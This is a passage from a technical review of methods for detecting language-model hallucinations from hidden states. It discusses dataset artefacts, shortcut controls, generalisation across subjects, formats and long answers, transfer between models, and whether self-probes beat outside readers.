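When a data set supplies ready-made answers, their wording can also reveal the label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined this problem in *PARALLAX*, using 22 detection methods, six data sets, and 12 open models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on the other eleven.

Four of the data sets put the answer text in the prompt, so the model reads an answer instead of writing one. In one of them, HaluEval, ChatGPT wrote the false answers (*HaluEval*, 2023). To measure how much the text reveals, Hussain and Kantarcioglu computed the word overlap between the false answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. This score uses nothing from the model under test. They flag a detector's result as a likely artefact if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the overlap score.

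The results for Llama-3.3-70B include Azaria and Mitchell's detector, SAPLMA, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own, DRIFT. DRIFT is a linear probe on the differences between hidden states at four upper layers. It is unrelated to the paper by Bhatnagar and colleagues also known as DRIFT.

| Data set | Word overlap | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
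| Legal cases | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench (several subjects) | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two other methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval. But DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when Llama wrote its own answers to the questions.

This fall is better evidence of a problem than the overlap score, which compares answers with a reference that a detector in use does not have. Most wrong answers will differ from the reference, whether or not their wording is unusual. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the words of the answers alone. SAPLMA's low score on HaluEval also suggests that not every probe could predict the label from the wording. The paper also reports inconsistent AUROCs for DRIFT on HaluEval, with 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in different tables.

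Part of the fall may also have occurred because Llama's own mistakes are probably more plausible to Llama than ChatGPT's inventions, and therefore harder to detect. In either case, the lower score is the relevant one for anyone building a detector, because the detector will have to judge the model's own answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the remaining two data sets as live, meaning the model answers freely. Almost every method scored close to chance on RAGTruth, but SAPLMA and DRIFT averaged 0.88 across the twelve models on HaluBench. Methods trained without correctness labels scored at most 0.68 with Llama-3.3-70B. Hussain and Kantarcioglu call such scores near chance, which is too harsh, since their confidence intervals typically extend only 0.024 to either side.

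The twelve models probably did not write the HaluBench answers, though. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced HaluBench, a collection of about 15,000 samples. According to *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2025), each sample contains a passage, a question, an answer that a language model has already written, and a verdict on that answer. Patronus AI, the company behind the data set, lists separate results for HaluEval and RAGTruth on its page *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)*, so some of the false answers may be the ones ChatGPT wrote for HaluEval. The sample in *PARALLAX* has exactly 250 correct and 250 wrong answers, which is also more likely if the answers came from a fixed collection than if the twelve models wrote them freely.

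If so, the 0.91 measures how well a probe can judge somebody else's answer against a passage, not how well it can tell when the frozen model lacks knowledge. This would explain why the model's size hardly mattered. Gemma-3-4b scored 0.90, almost the same as a model more than fifteen times as large. Wording may also help the probe, since word overlap scores 0.77 in the main results, although a figure in the same paper shows about 0.50 for the live data sets.

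### More realistic false statements

Azaria and Mitchell created many of their false statements by replacing the right word with a random one, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment with more plausible falsehoods on two older models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. For each model, they chose false statements whose probability under the model was similar to or higher than that of the true ones, and left out facts that the model did not seem to know.

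A detector trained on the original statements and reading the middle layer of Llama 2 was 83% accurate on original statements about new topics, but only 74% on plausible ones. On statements about animals, its accuracy fell from 79% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on plausible statements raised the 74% average to 77%. The detector benefited from absurd falsehoods but did not depend on them entirely.

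Servedio and colleagues then had the models write the answers. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, graded the answers with GPT-4o mini, and kept only the questions that the model got right about half the time, so the detector could not use topic or difficulty to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its average accuracy was between 56% and 59%, depending on the model and layer.

By contrast, the probes of Lee and colleagues, which judged ready-made answers, had an average AUROC of 0.95. The two experiments used different models and measures, so they do not isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, but a difference this large is a good reason to distrust results from ready-made answers. The test by Servedio and colleagues is also harder than normal use, because it excludes questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong.

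Even when the model writes the answers, their text can still contain cues to whether they are correct. For example, long answers may contain more mistakes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of the visible answer predicted correctness as well as or better than probes on hidden states.

### Documents and length

Hidden states also reflect aspects of the prompt that have little to do with whether the model knows the answer. In *GRADE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions with and without a retrieved document, and plotted its last-layer hidden states in two dimensions. The points separated by whether the prompt included a document, not by whether the answer was correct. If documents usually help the model answer correctly, a detector trained on both kinds of prompt could do well just by recognising whether a document is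 present.

The hidden states may still contain information about correctness that the plot does not show, because two dimensions can show only the most prominent differences and a probe can use much smaller ones. In the same paper, a detector that read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 on three sets of factual questions.

Wang, Liang and colleagues instead propose a detector that uses gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to reduce a given loss. Before the model answers, the loss is the entropy of its next-token probabilities, so the gradient describes the changes that would make the model more certain. After it answers, the loss is the negative log-probability of its answer. The researchers never apply these changes, so the model stays frozen.

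In the part of each layer that they examine, the gradient is a weighted sum of hidden states, so it can only point in directions that the hidden states already cover. GRADE estimates how large a share of these directions the gradient uses. To count directions, it adds up their strengths, λ, and divides the sum by the largest:

*r* = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ) / λ₁

Suppose the gradient has strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, while the hidden states have four equal strengths. Then *r* is 2 for the gradient and 4 for the hidden states, and the ratio is 0.5. A longer prompt tends to increase both values of *r*, so it affects the ratio less. On a set of HotpotQA questions that the model could not answer even with documents, prompt length had a correlation of 0.59 with the hidden states' *r* and 0.18 with the ratio. A small network takes the ratios from all layers as input and predicts whether the model can answer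 the question.

With Llama 3.1 8B, GRADE scored 0.89 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, before the model had answered, while the hidden-state detector scored 0.79. The researchers also trained both detectors on prompts without documents and tested them on prompts with documents. GRADE did much better on HotpotQA (0.84 against 0.67), but not on TriviaQA (0.81 against 0.82). Rephrasing the questions changed GRADE's accuracy by 6% on TriviaQA and the other detector's by 16%, but the two differed little on Natural Questions.

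These scores somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the researchers dropped the questions that the model got right only some of the time, which made up 8% to 23% of each data set. GRADE also flagged 73% of 500 questions to which the model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. But this test included no correct answers, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

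The main comparisons show that GRADE depends less on length and documents, but they do not include a detector that reads only the question, so they cannot rule out that GRADE relies on topic or difficulty. GRADE also requires a backward pass through the large model to compute the gradients, which takes more computation than reading hidden states.

### Five controls

Each of the following controls rules out a different explanation for a high score:

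| Control | What to do | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Train a simple classifier on the words, length and format of the question and answer | Visible features of the text explain the whole score |
| Sentence-embedding baseline | Train the same kind of detector on vectors from a small embedding model | Topic, question type or general meaning explains the whole score |
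| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the training labels and repeat every step, including the choice of layer | The procedure produces high scores by chance |
| Balancing by topic | Use equal numbers of right and wrong answers in each topic | The detector only knows which topics are hard |
| Swapped answers | Use the right answer to one question as the wrong answer to another | The answer's wording reveals the label without the question |

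To pass either of the first two controls, a detector must clearly outperform the baseline on the same test questions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes that do this, although they predict which capability a query requires, not whether the answer is correct. On 220 queries with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate, compared with about 62% for three text baselines, one of which used sentence embeddings.

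Shuffling the labels can't reveal a shortcut, because it breaks the label's connection with topic and wording as well as with knowledge. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, after training the detectors. This gives an average AUROC of about 0.5 for any detector, and did so even for the HaluEval results they had classed as artefacts. Shuffling the training labels is more useful, because a score well above 0.5 then indicates a mistake in the procedure, such as choosing the best of 36 layers on the test questions.

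Balancing works only for topics that somebody has identified. After Seo and colleagues removed the cues they knew about, their question-only detector still scored between 0.55 and 0.62, so the data must have contained other cues. When there are too few examples to balance, computing the AUROC separately for each topic serves the same purpose. In the geography and history example, this would give 0.5 for both topics.

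Swapping answers between questions makes each answer appear once as right and once as wrong, so a detector cannot predict the label from the answer's length or wording alone. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* applies this control to a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Each wrong position is the right one for another path. A classifier given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.500. A probe on the hidden states scored 0.70 on short paths, which the model could partly follow, and 0.58 on paths too long for it to follow.

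The swapped answers should be of the same type as the ones they replace, since a date is obviously a wrong answer to "Who wrote this novel?" Even then, they are not the model's own mistakes, so a detector that passes this test still needs to be tested on answers that the model wrote. Kapoor and colleagues used both swapped answers and sentence embeddings as controls in 2024, when they trained large models to judge their own answers.

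### When a difficulty cue is still useful

Someone who only wants fewer wrong answers may not care how the detector finds them. In the geography and history example, a system that looked up every history question would catch 400 of the 450 mistakes but make 100 unnecessary searches. That is a good result for a rule that needs no access to hidden states. The rule will keep working as long as users ask a similar mix of questions and the model's strengths stay the same.

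The rule is useless if every user asks about history, because the system would then look up everything. If the developer switches to a model that answers history questions well but geography questions poorly, the rule becomes harmful and someone has to collect new labels, even though the detector once scored 0.85.

Topic and difficulty also don't help a detector find exceptions. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that knows little history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A detector that relies on topic would reject the model's correct answers about Lincoln along with its guesses about other historical figures.

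A difficulty cue also cannot help to choose between two answers to the same question, since the question is equally difficult either way. Hidden states may help here. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined them early in a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Across different questions, they added little to what difficulty, length and token probabilities already predicted, but they still helped to distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. A system that samples several answers and keeps the best one could therefore benefit from reading hidden states, even if a simple difficulty score is enough to decide which questions to look up.

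## Testing the detector on new subjects, formats and tasks

Most controls for shortcuts use questions from a single data set. In practice, a detector also has to handle questions unlike any it was trained on, and it may do much worse on these than on held-out questions from the same data set. The size of the drop depends on how the new questions differ from the training questions.

### Kinds of shift

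A detector trained on short trivia questions put to one large model may later be used under different conditions. Users may ask about a new subject, such as medicine, or use a new format, such as multiple choice or a statement to confirm. They may set tasks that need a different skill, such as solving a maths problem instead of recalling a fact, or want several paragraphs instead of a short answer. The developer may also replace the large model with a new version.

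A change of subject is probably the mildest of these. The larger model still has to recall facts, so its hidden states may still show whether a name is familiar. A maths problem may contain no names, so the detector may not be able to use that signal. Replacing the larger model is a bigger change, because the same entry of the hidden state can reflect unfamiliar names in one model and something unrelated in another. The labels change too, since the new model can recall different facts.

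A random split, which sets aside perhaps a fifth of the questions at random, does not test whether the detector works on new subjects, formats or tasks. Suppose a data set consists of 10,000 questions of the form "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The training and test questions then share their wording and nearly all their countries. If the model does badly on Indonesian cities, the detector can learn to distrust Indonesian-looking names, which will raise its test score. That score does not show whether the detector would work on questions about birth years.

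Holding out whole data sets is a better test. With seven data sets, a researcher trains the detector on six, tests it on the seventh, and repeats this until each has served as the test set. The researcher must also choose the layer, the token and the penalty on large weights using only the six training sets. Because some data sets are easier than others, the researcher also needs to compare the detector with two alternatives on the seventh set. A detector trained on that set shows how much worse the original does on data it wasn't trained on, and a score based on the model's output probabilities, which needs no training, shows whether the original is worth using there.

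Srey and colleagues measured how much a random split can overstate a detector's performance on new kinds of data. They used seven data sets in three formats: short answers, yes-no questions and multiple choice. Linear probes on the last hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.82 across five models when tested on held-out questions from the training data set. For one of these models, Qwen-3-8B, the average was 0.79 on other data sets in the same format, but only 0.60 on data sets in a different format.

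### Recall, common sense and mathematics

Before 2024, several studies had found that probes do worse on new data sets but stay above chance. Some researchers took this as evidence that models represent truth in one universal way. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on ten data sets and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. The tasks included trivia, film roles, common-sense puzzles, film reviews and mathematics.

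For Mistral-7B-Instruct, reading the hidden state at the word that makes the answer right or wrong, instead of at the end of the text, raised the probe's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.71 to 0.85. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", that word is "Hartford". The probe scored 0.92 on both mathematics and puzzles about which person a pronoun refers to. The best method based on the model's outputs, which takes the lowest score the model gave to any token of the answer, reached 0.75 on trivia, 0.71 on mathematics and 0.53 on the puzzles.

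Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other data sets. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat the output-based method, which had no training. The exceptions were mainly pairs of tasks that need the same skill, such as recalling facts or using common sense. They conclude that models have several skill-specific signs of truth and no universal one.

Two choices in the experiment make transfer look better than it would be in practice. Reversed rankings counted as successes, so an AUROC of 0.35 became 0.65, and the results come from the layer and token that worked best on the test data set. Neither choice is possible without labels for the new task. This strengthens the case that these probes do not carry over between skills.

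Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, ran a related test with probes that read only the question. Each probe scored questions along the difference between the model's mean activations on questions it answered correctly and on those it did not. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on three new subjects: the countries of cities, the birth years of notable people and the winners of Olympic medals. Their baseline was a text classifier trained on sentence embeddings of the same questions.

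With Llama 3.3 70B, the probe scored 0.83 on trivia, 0.88 on cities, 0.77 on medals and 0.71 on birth years, while the text classifier scored 0.76, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.58. For the other five models, the text classifier was better on trivia, but the probe was better on every new subject, except on medals for one model. Cues in the wording are most useful on familiar data, and Seo and colleagues likewise found that, on ParaRel, the advantage of hidden states grew when the topics were new.

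Part of the probe's success may be less useful than it seems, because the probe got credit for predicting refusals that any user can see. Some models replied "I don't know" to some questions. The researchers counted these replies as wrong, and the probe gave those questions especially low scores.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models represent factual and arithmetical correctness differently. However, the probes scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so arithmetic alone can't explain the low scores. Word problems take several steps, which the model has probably not carried out by the end of the question.

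Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on new GSM8K problems, so that explanation is also incomplete. The hidden state must therefore contain some sign of which problems are too hard, but in a direction that probes trained on trivia do not learn. Training on more trivia doesn't help. About 2,560 questions gave the same performance on other subjects as the full 48,540, and the GSM8K score stayed near chance at every size.

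### Inputs that hold up better

Hidden states also reflect topic and format, so Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of input to the detector, including some that compress the model's activity into a few numbers.

The best of these under a change of format was internal variance, which consists of three numbers. One measures how much the hidden state's direction varies between layers. For each layer, the calculation averages the hidden states over the answer and scales the result to length 1, giving a vector *u*. It then averages these vectors over all the layers:

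*V* = 1 − ‖average of *u*‖

If two layers point in the same direction, their average has length 1 and *V* is 0, while if they are at right angles, the average has length 0.71 and *V* is 0.29. The second number measures how widely the layers' hidden states spread overall, and the third is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. A linear probe on this input has only four parameters.

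On familiar data, internal variance scored 0.76, below the last hidden state's 0.82. On data sets in a different format, it scored 0.75 with Qwen-3-8B, while the last hidden state scored 0.60. Another input, the share of the model's attention that goes to the question rather than to its own answer so far, scored 0.82 on new data sets in the same format but 0.55 on those in a different one.

Compressing a detector's inputs does not guarantee that it will transfer to new data. Probes trained on entropy alone scored 0.39 on new data sets in the same format, which means they ranked answers the wrong way round. Probes trained on other single numbers showed similar reversals, depending on the training data. With Gemma-3-12B, compressed inputs again tended to transfer better, but the ranking of individual inputs changed considerably. Larger detectors generally transferred worse than linear probes.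 A developer who expects new tasks should therefore compare several inputs on held-out data sets, using the model that the detector will monitor.

### Finding made-up details in long answers

Uncertainty heads score each claim in a long answer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations because these have clear boundaries in the text.

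The researchers started with LongFact, a collection of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many of their own, including requests for biographies, citations and accounts of court cases. A large model wrote the answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in them, searched the web for evidence and labelled each as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The researchers counted the last two labels as hallucinations.

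A linear probe then learned to give high scores to tokens in hallucinated entities. Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the final digits of the year in "born in 2002". The probe therefore learned from every token at first, then increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity. An entity's final score was its highest token score.

To check the labels, a person independently judged 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also inserted errors into Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of 904 errors but wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If 16% of the labels in each class were wrong, and the mistakes had nothing to do with the detector's scores, even a perfect detector would appear to score only

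0.5 + (1 − 0.16 − 0.16) × 0.5 = 0.84

The linear probes scored 0.85 to 0.87 on LongFact. Either the labels are better than these small checks suggest, or the probes learned some of the labeller's mistakes. For example, they could have learned to flag real but obscure names that a web search finds no evidence for.

The probes still did much better than a version of semantic entropy adapted for long texts. With Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.87 on LongFact and semantic entropy scored 0.71. On HealthBench, a set of medical prompts kept out of training, the scores were 0.87 and 0.60. Training LoRA matrices together with the probe raised its scores to 0.90 on LongFact and 0.91 on HealthBench, but LoRA changes the hidden states, so the large model is no longer frozen.

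The linear probe still makes many errors at an AUROC of 0.87. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities in LongFact, it caught 65% of the hallucinated ones. It can also miss false links between real entities, such as a real book credited to the wrong author, since neither name is made up.

*Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* concludes that output probability and entropy alone can't reliably beat guessing on long texts. That seems too pessimistic, since Obeso and colleagues found that these measures scored 0.71 to 0.76 on LongFact. Probes have a clearer advantage on long answers than on short ones. On short trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, entropy scored 0.94, slightly above the linear probe's 0.92.

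### From made-up names to mathematical errors

Obeso and colleagues also applied their probes to MATH, a set of competition problems, without training them on any mathematics. With Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.86 at telling wrong solutions from right ones, and semantic entropy scored 0.79. With Llama-3.1-8B, both scored about 0.85. Only the probe on the larger model met the standard of Orgad and colleagues, that a probe should add information beyond the model's outputs.

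This result is consistent with the failure on GSM8K, because the probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had to predict mistakes from the question, whereas these probes read the solution as the model wrote it. The hidden states may reflect uncertainty at the step where a calculation goes wrong, much as they do when the model makes up a date.

The experiment doesn't establish that this is what the probes detect. A solution's score was the highest score of any of its tokens, so longer solutions had more chances to get a high score. Hard problems tend to have longer solutions and more mistakes. Comparing the probes with a predictor that uses only solution length would show how much length matters.

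### Short answers as training for long ones

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but probes trained on them did worse on long answers in a test by Obeso and colleagues. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B on either trivia or LongFact and tested them on both. On long answers, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 AUROC below those trained on LongFact, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. The LongFact-trained probes transferred better, scoring less than 0.05 below the trivia-trained ones on trivia.

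Han, Band and colleagues also trained simple probes on long answers, in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025). According to Srey and colleagues, these probes detected factual errors in text about new people and things and in text from other models. Srey and colleagues tried the harder task of applying probes trained on short answers to long ones. They trained the probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers, then had three models write about people, books, cities, films and other subjects. One language model split the texts into individual claims, and another judged whether each was true.

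For Qwen-3-8B, the probe on internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.68 across eight sets of texts, ranging from 0.59 on historical events to 0.78 on films. A probe on the last hidden state averaged 0.58. When the researchers instead trained this kind of probe on 256 claims from biographies, it averaged 0.62.

Probes trained on benchmarks are thus a usable starting point when nobody has labelled any long answers, but the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities also scored 0.68 without any training. For the other two models, the best probes trained on benchmarks also did about as well as the best methods without training. A developer could start with entropy just as easily, and would need a probe only after collecting labels to train it on.

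Even a small change of subject can lower the probe's score when there are few training labels. The probe trained on 256 biography claims scored 0.78 on new claims from the same collection, but 0.65 on a second collection about other people. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because the judge had reference texts for the first collection but not for the second or any of the other subjects.

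### Moving to another large model

When a developer replaces the large model, the old labelled answers may still be useful. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral-Small-24B on answers that Llama-3.1-8B had written. It scored within 0.02 AUROC of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. The new model has to process the old texts to produce hidden states, but the developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive step of checking the facts.

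They also tested probes with LoRA on text from other models. Across five models, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from smaller models was easier to classify. Srey and colleagues found something similar with their pretrained probes. On Qwen-3-8B's texts, internal variance scored 0.69 when computed with Qwen-3-4B and 0.68 with Qwen-3-8B itself, but only 0.64 with Gemma-3-12B. Gnosis also worked on answers from larger models of the same family.

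These results show that a detector can often find errors in text that its own model did not write, but they don't explain how. The reading model may have learned the correct facts and detect that the text contradicts them. The names may instead be unfamiliar to the model, which would help identify errors because models trained on similar text tend to lack the same obscure facts. Or the probe may detect features of made-up text, such as suspiciously precise details.

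Reusing labels still means training a new probe. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to reuse the detector itself on other models. Their detector, FacLens, is a small network that reads a model's hidden state for a question before the model answers. They tested it with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each detector did well on the model it was trained on, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame. It did poorly when applied directly to another model's hidden states.

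They then trained the network on both models at once, using correctness labels for the old model only. The network turns each hidden state into a shorter list of features. Training rewards it for predicting the old model's mistakes and for making the two models' features look alike. In the simplest version, the loss is

total loss = prediction loss on the old model + ‖*m*<sub>old</sub> − *m*<sub>new</sub>‖²

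where *m*<sub>old</sub> and *m*<sub>new</sub> are the average features for the two models. If the averages are (1, 3) and (2, 1), the second term is 1² + 2² = 5, and training pushes it towards zero. The new model has to read the training questions but does not have to answer them. After this alignment, the detector worked well on the new model, especially when the two were of similar size.

Alignment cannot show which facts the new model has learned, because training never uses the new model's answers. The method probably works because the same questions are hard for both models. On PopQA, Wikipedia page views for a question's subject predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79, without any access to the models. If the new model is much stronger, it will know many facts the old one didn't, and the aligned detector may still flag questions about them.

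### Which shifts a detector survives

The table compares scores on familiar and new data. The rows from Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues are for Llama 3.3 70B, and the first two rows from Obeso and colleagues are for linear probes on the same model. For Srey and colleagues, the scores on familiar data are averages over five models, and the scores on new data are for Qwen-3-8B.

| What changed | Training data | Test data | Familiar AUROC | New AUROC |
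|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Trivia questions (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Subject | Same | Olympic medals | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Skill, before the answer | Same | School maths word problems | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Data set | Short benchmark answers, last hidden state (Srey and colleagues) | Other data sets, same format | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Format | Same | Other formats | 0.82 | 0.60 |
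| Format | Short benchmark answers, internal variance | Other formats | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Length, subject and format | Same, all seven data sets | Claims in long texts | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Subject, long answers | Long answers and trivia (Obeso and colleagues) | Medical answers | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Skill, during the answer | Same | Competition maths | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Author of the text | One model's answers, with LoRA | Other models' answers | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.02 to 0.04 lower |

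Detectors usually work on a new subject if the task is still to recall facts and the training data are varied. They work on a new format only with suitable inputs, and their performance drops considerably when they move from short to long answers. When the task requires a new skill, probes that use only the question fail, but a probe that uses the answer may still work.

Obeso and colleagues' detectors lost the least performance and had the most varied training data, about 25,000 answers from five models. Srey and colleagues had at most about 7,000 short answers. The two studies differed in too many other ways to prove that variety was the reason, but it is the most promising explanation to test. Someone building a detector for long answers should label long answers about many subjects, and keep at least one subject and one task entirely out of training.

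## Testing whether the detector needs the large model's own internal state

A detector can often find errors in another model's text without reading that model's hidden states. If it finds them as well as a detector that does read the hidden states, one small open model could check the answers of any system, including commercial ones that don't expose them. Otherwise, only people with access to a model's hidden states can get the best warnings.

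### Self-probes and outside readers

Suppose a researcher wants to predict whether model A will answer a question correctly. A self-probe is a detector that uses A's hidden states. An outside reader uses either the text alone or the hidden states of another model, B, given the same text. The researcher trains both on the same labels, which record whether A was right. If the self-probe predicts this better than every outside reader, A has privileged knowledge, meaning that its hidden states contain information about its correctness that an outside reader can't use.

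A detector that sees the question but not the large model's hidden states still has, in principle, the information in those states, because the large model computes them from the question. The test can therefore show only which input makes it easiest to learn to predict whether the large model is correct.

The result also depends on the choice of outside reader. Seo and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, which is far smaller than LLaMA-3-8B, so LLaMA's hidden states may have done better partly because of general knowledge that any model of LLaMA's size would have. A fairer test uses an outside reader about as large as A.

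### Predicting correctness from past answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with very large predictors in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on about 10,000 graded answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model learned to predict whether its own answers were correct and, separately, whether the other model's were. One version of the predictor saw only the question, and the other also saw the answer.

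Accuracy is a poor measure here. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so a predictor that always said "correct" would be right about 78% of the time. From the question alone, the two trained predictors reached 77.6% and 78.2% on Llama's results. The AUROCs are more informative:

| Model whose correctness is predicted | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
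| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

When shown the answer, Qwen detected Llama's mistakes much better than Llama did. Qwen is the stronger model, scoring 83.5% on MMLU, so it more often produces the right answer itself and can detect that Llama's is wrong. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a predictor's general strength matters more than whether it is evaluating its own answers.

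Averaging over both models cancels out the difference in their general strength. When the predictor sees only the question, self-prediction leads by about 0.013, and in two pairs of smaller models it leads by 0.005 and 0.009. When the predictor also sees the answer, self-prediction falls behind by 0.014 to 0.017 in the two pairs tested. All these differences are small enough to be chance, but the pattern makes sense. A model may be slightly better at telling whether it knows a subject, but worse at spotting a mistake it has just written, because it has already rated that answer as plausible.

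The researchers also trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the MMLU answers of eight models. It scored 0.867 at predicting whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, while a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.835. On Phi-3-mini, which was left out of its training, it scored 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's answers.

These results show that other models' records are useful, but they leave open whether a model's own state also helps. The general predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each specialised one. It is also a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, so in the first comparison both predictors started from the model they were judging, while in the second comparison neither did.

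The general predictor seems to learn mostly about answers rather than the particular models that gave them. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, removing the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. A predictor with 8 billion parameters can store many facts and check an answer against them. Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned models could likewise judge other models' answers. A linear probe can't store those facts, so it needs a separate test.

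### How agreement hides a difference

In *Masked by Consensus*, researchers from the Technion, IBM and Harvard used linear probes to predict whether Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B would answer questions correctly. For each model, they compared probes on its own hidden states with probes on those of the other two models and of an 8-billion-parameter embedding model, which turns text into vectors and does not answer questions. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of the question, before any answer, from every fifth layer, and the researchers averaged the AUROC over these layers.

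TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA (without its supporting documents) tested recall of facts. MATH and GSM1K (a set of about 1,000 school word problems) tested mathematics.

On the full sets of questions, self-probes had no reliable advantage. On factual questions, the self-probe and the best outside reader differed by at most 0.012 for Llama and Qwen. Gemma's self-probe led by 0.017 to 0.021, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' results, so its lead may come from representing questions better. In mathematics, no model's self-probe led.

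The researchers suspected that the models were too similar for this comparison to be very informative. Any two were both right or both wrong on 77% to 83% of the factual questions, depending on the data set, and on 72% to 82% of the mathematical ones. An outside reader can therefore do well by detecting whether B knows the answer, without learning anything specific to A.

Suppose A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 500 and both are wrong on 300. On the other 200, only A is right on half and only B on the other half. A detector that predicts B's correctness perfectly then predicts A's correctly on 800 questions and wrongly on all 200 disagreements. Used as an error score for A, it flags 75% of A's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, which gives an AUROC of

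(0.75 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.79

On the 200 disagreements alone, the detector's AUROC is 0, because it gives every right answer from A a higher error score than any wrong one. A detector can therefore reach an AUROC of 0.79 on all questions without any information about how A differs from B.

### What remains when models disagree

The researchers therefore tested the probes again on the disagreement subset, the questions that one of the two compared models answers correctly and the other answers wrongly. They reused the probes trained on all questions, because an outside reader trained only on disagreements could have learned to predict that one model is right whenever the other seems wrong.

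The table shows how far the self-probe led the best outside reader, with the range across the three models. Negative numbers mean the outside reader did better.

| Data set | All questions | Disagreement subset |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka (facts) | −0.005 to 0.017 | 0.016 to 0.032 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | −0.010 to 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.034 |
| HotpotQA (facts) | −0.012 to 0.021 | 0.015 to 0.025 |
| MATH | −0.006 to 0.000 | −0.011 to −0.004 |
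| GSM1K | −0.025 to −0.011 | −0.060 to 0.012 |

On factual questions, the self-probe led by a statistically significant margin in all nine combinations of model and data set. Replacing the linear probes with small networks gave similar results. In mathematics there was no consistent lead. Adding the larger Qwen3-32B as a possible outside reader widened the outside readers' lead on GSM1K to as much as 0.173, although each pair of the original three models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those questions.

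The factual lead also grew with depth. It was close to zero in the early layers, became reliably positive between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, and increased after that. This fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which later layers copy the fact to the end of the prompt, where these probes take their input.

However, the self-probes themselves do badly on these questions. The paper summarises the lead as about 5%, which is not 0.05 of AUROC. It is the share of the distance between the outside reader's score *E* and a perfect score that the self-probe, with score *S*, closes:

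share = (*S* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

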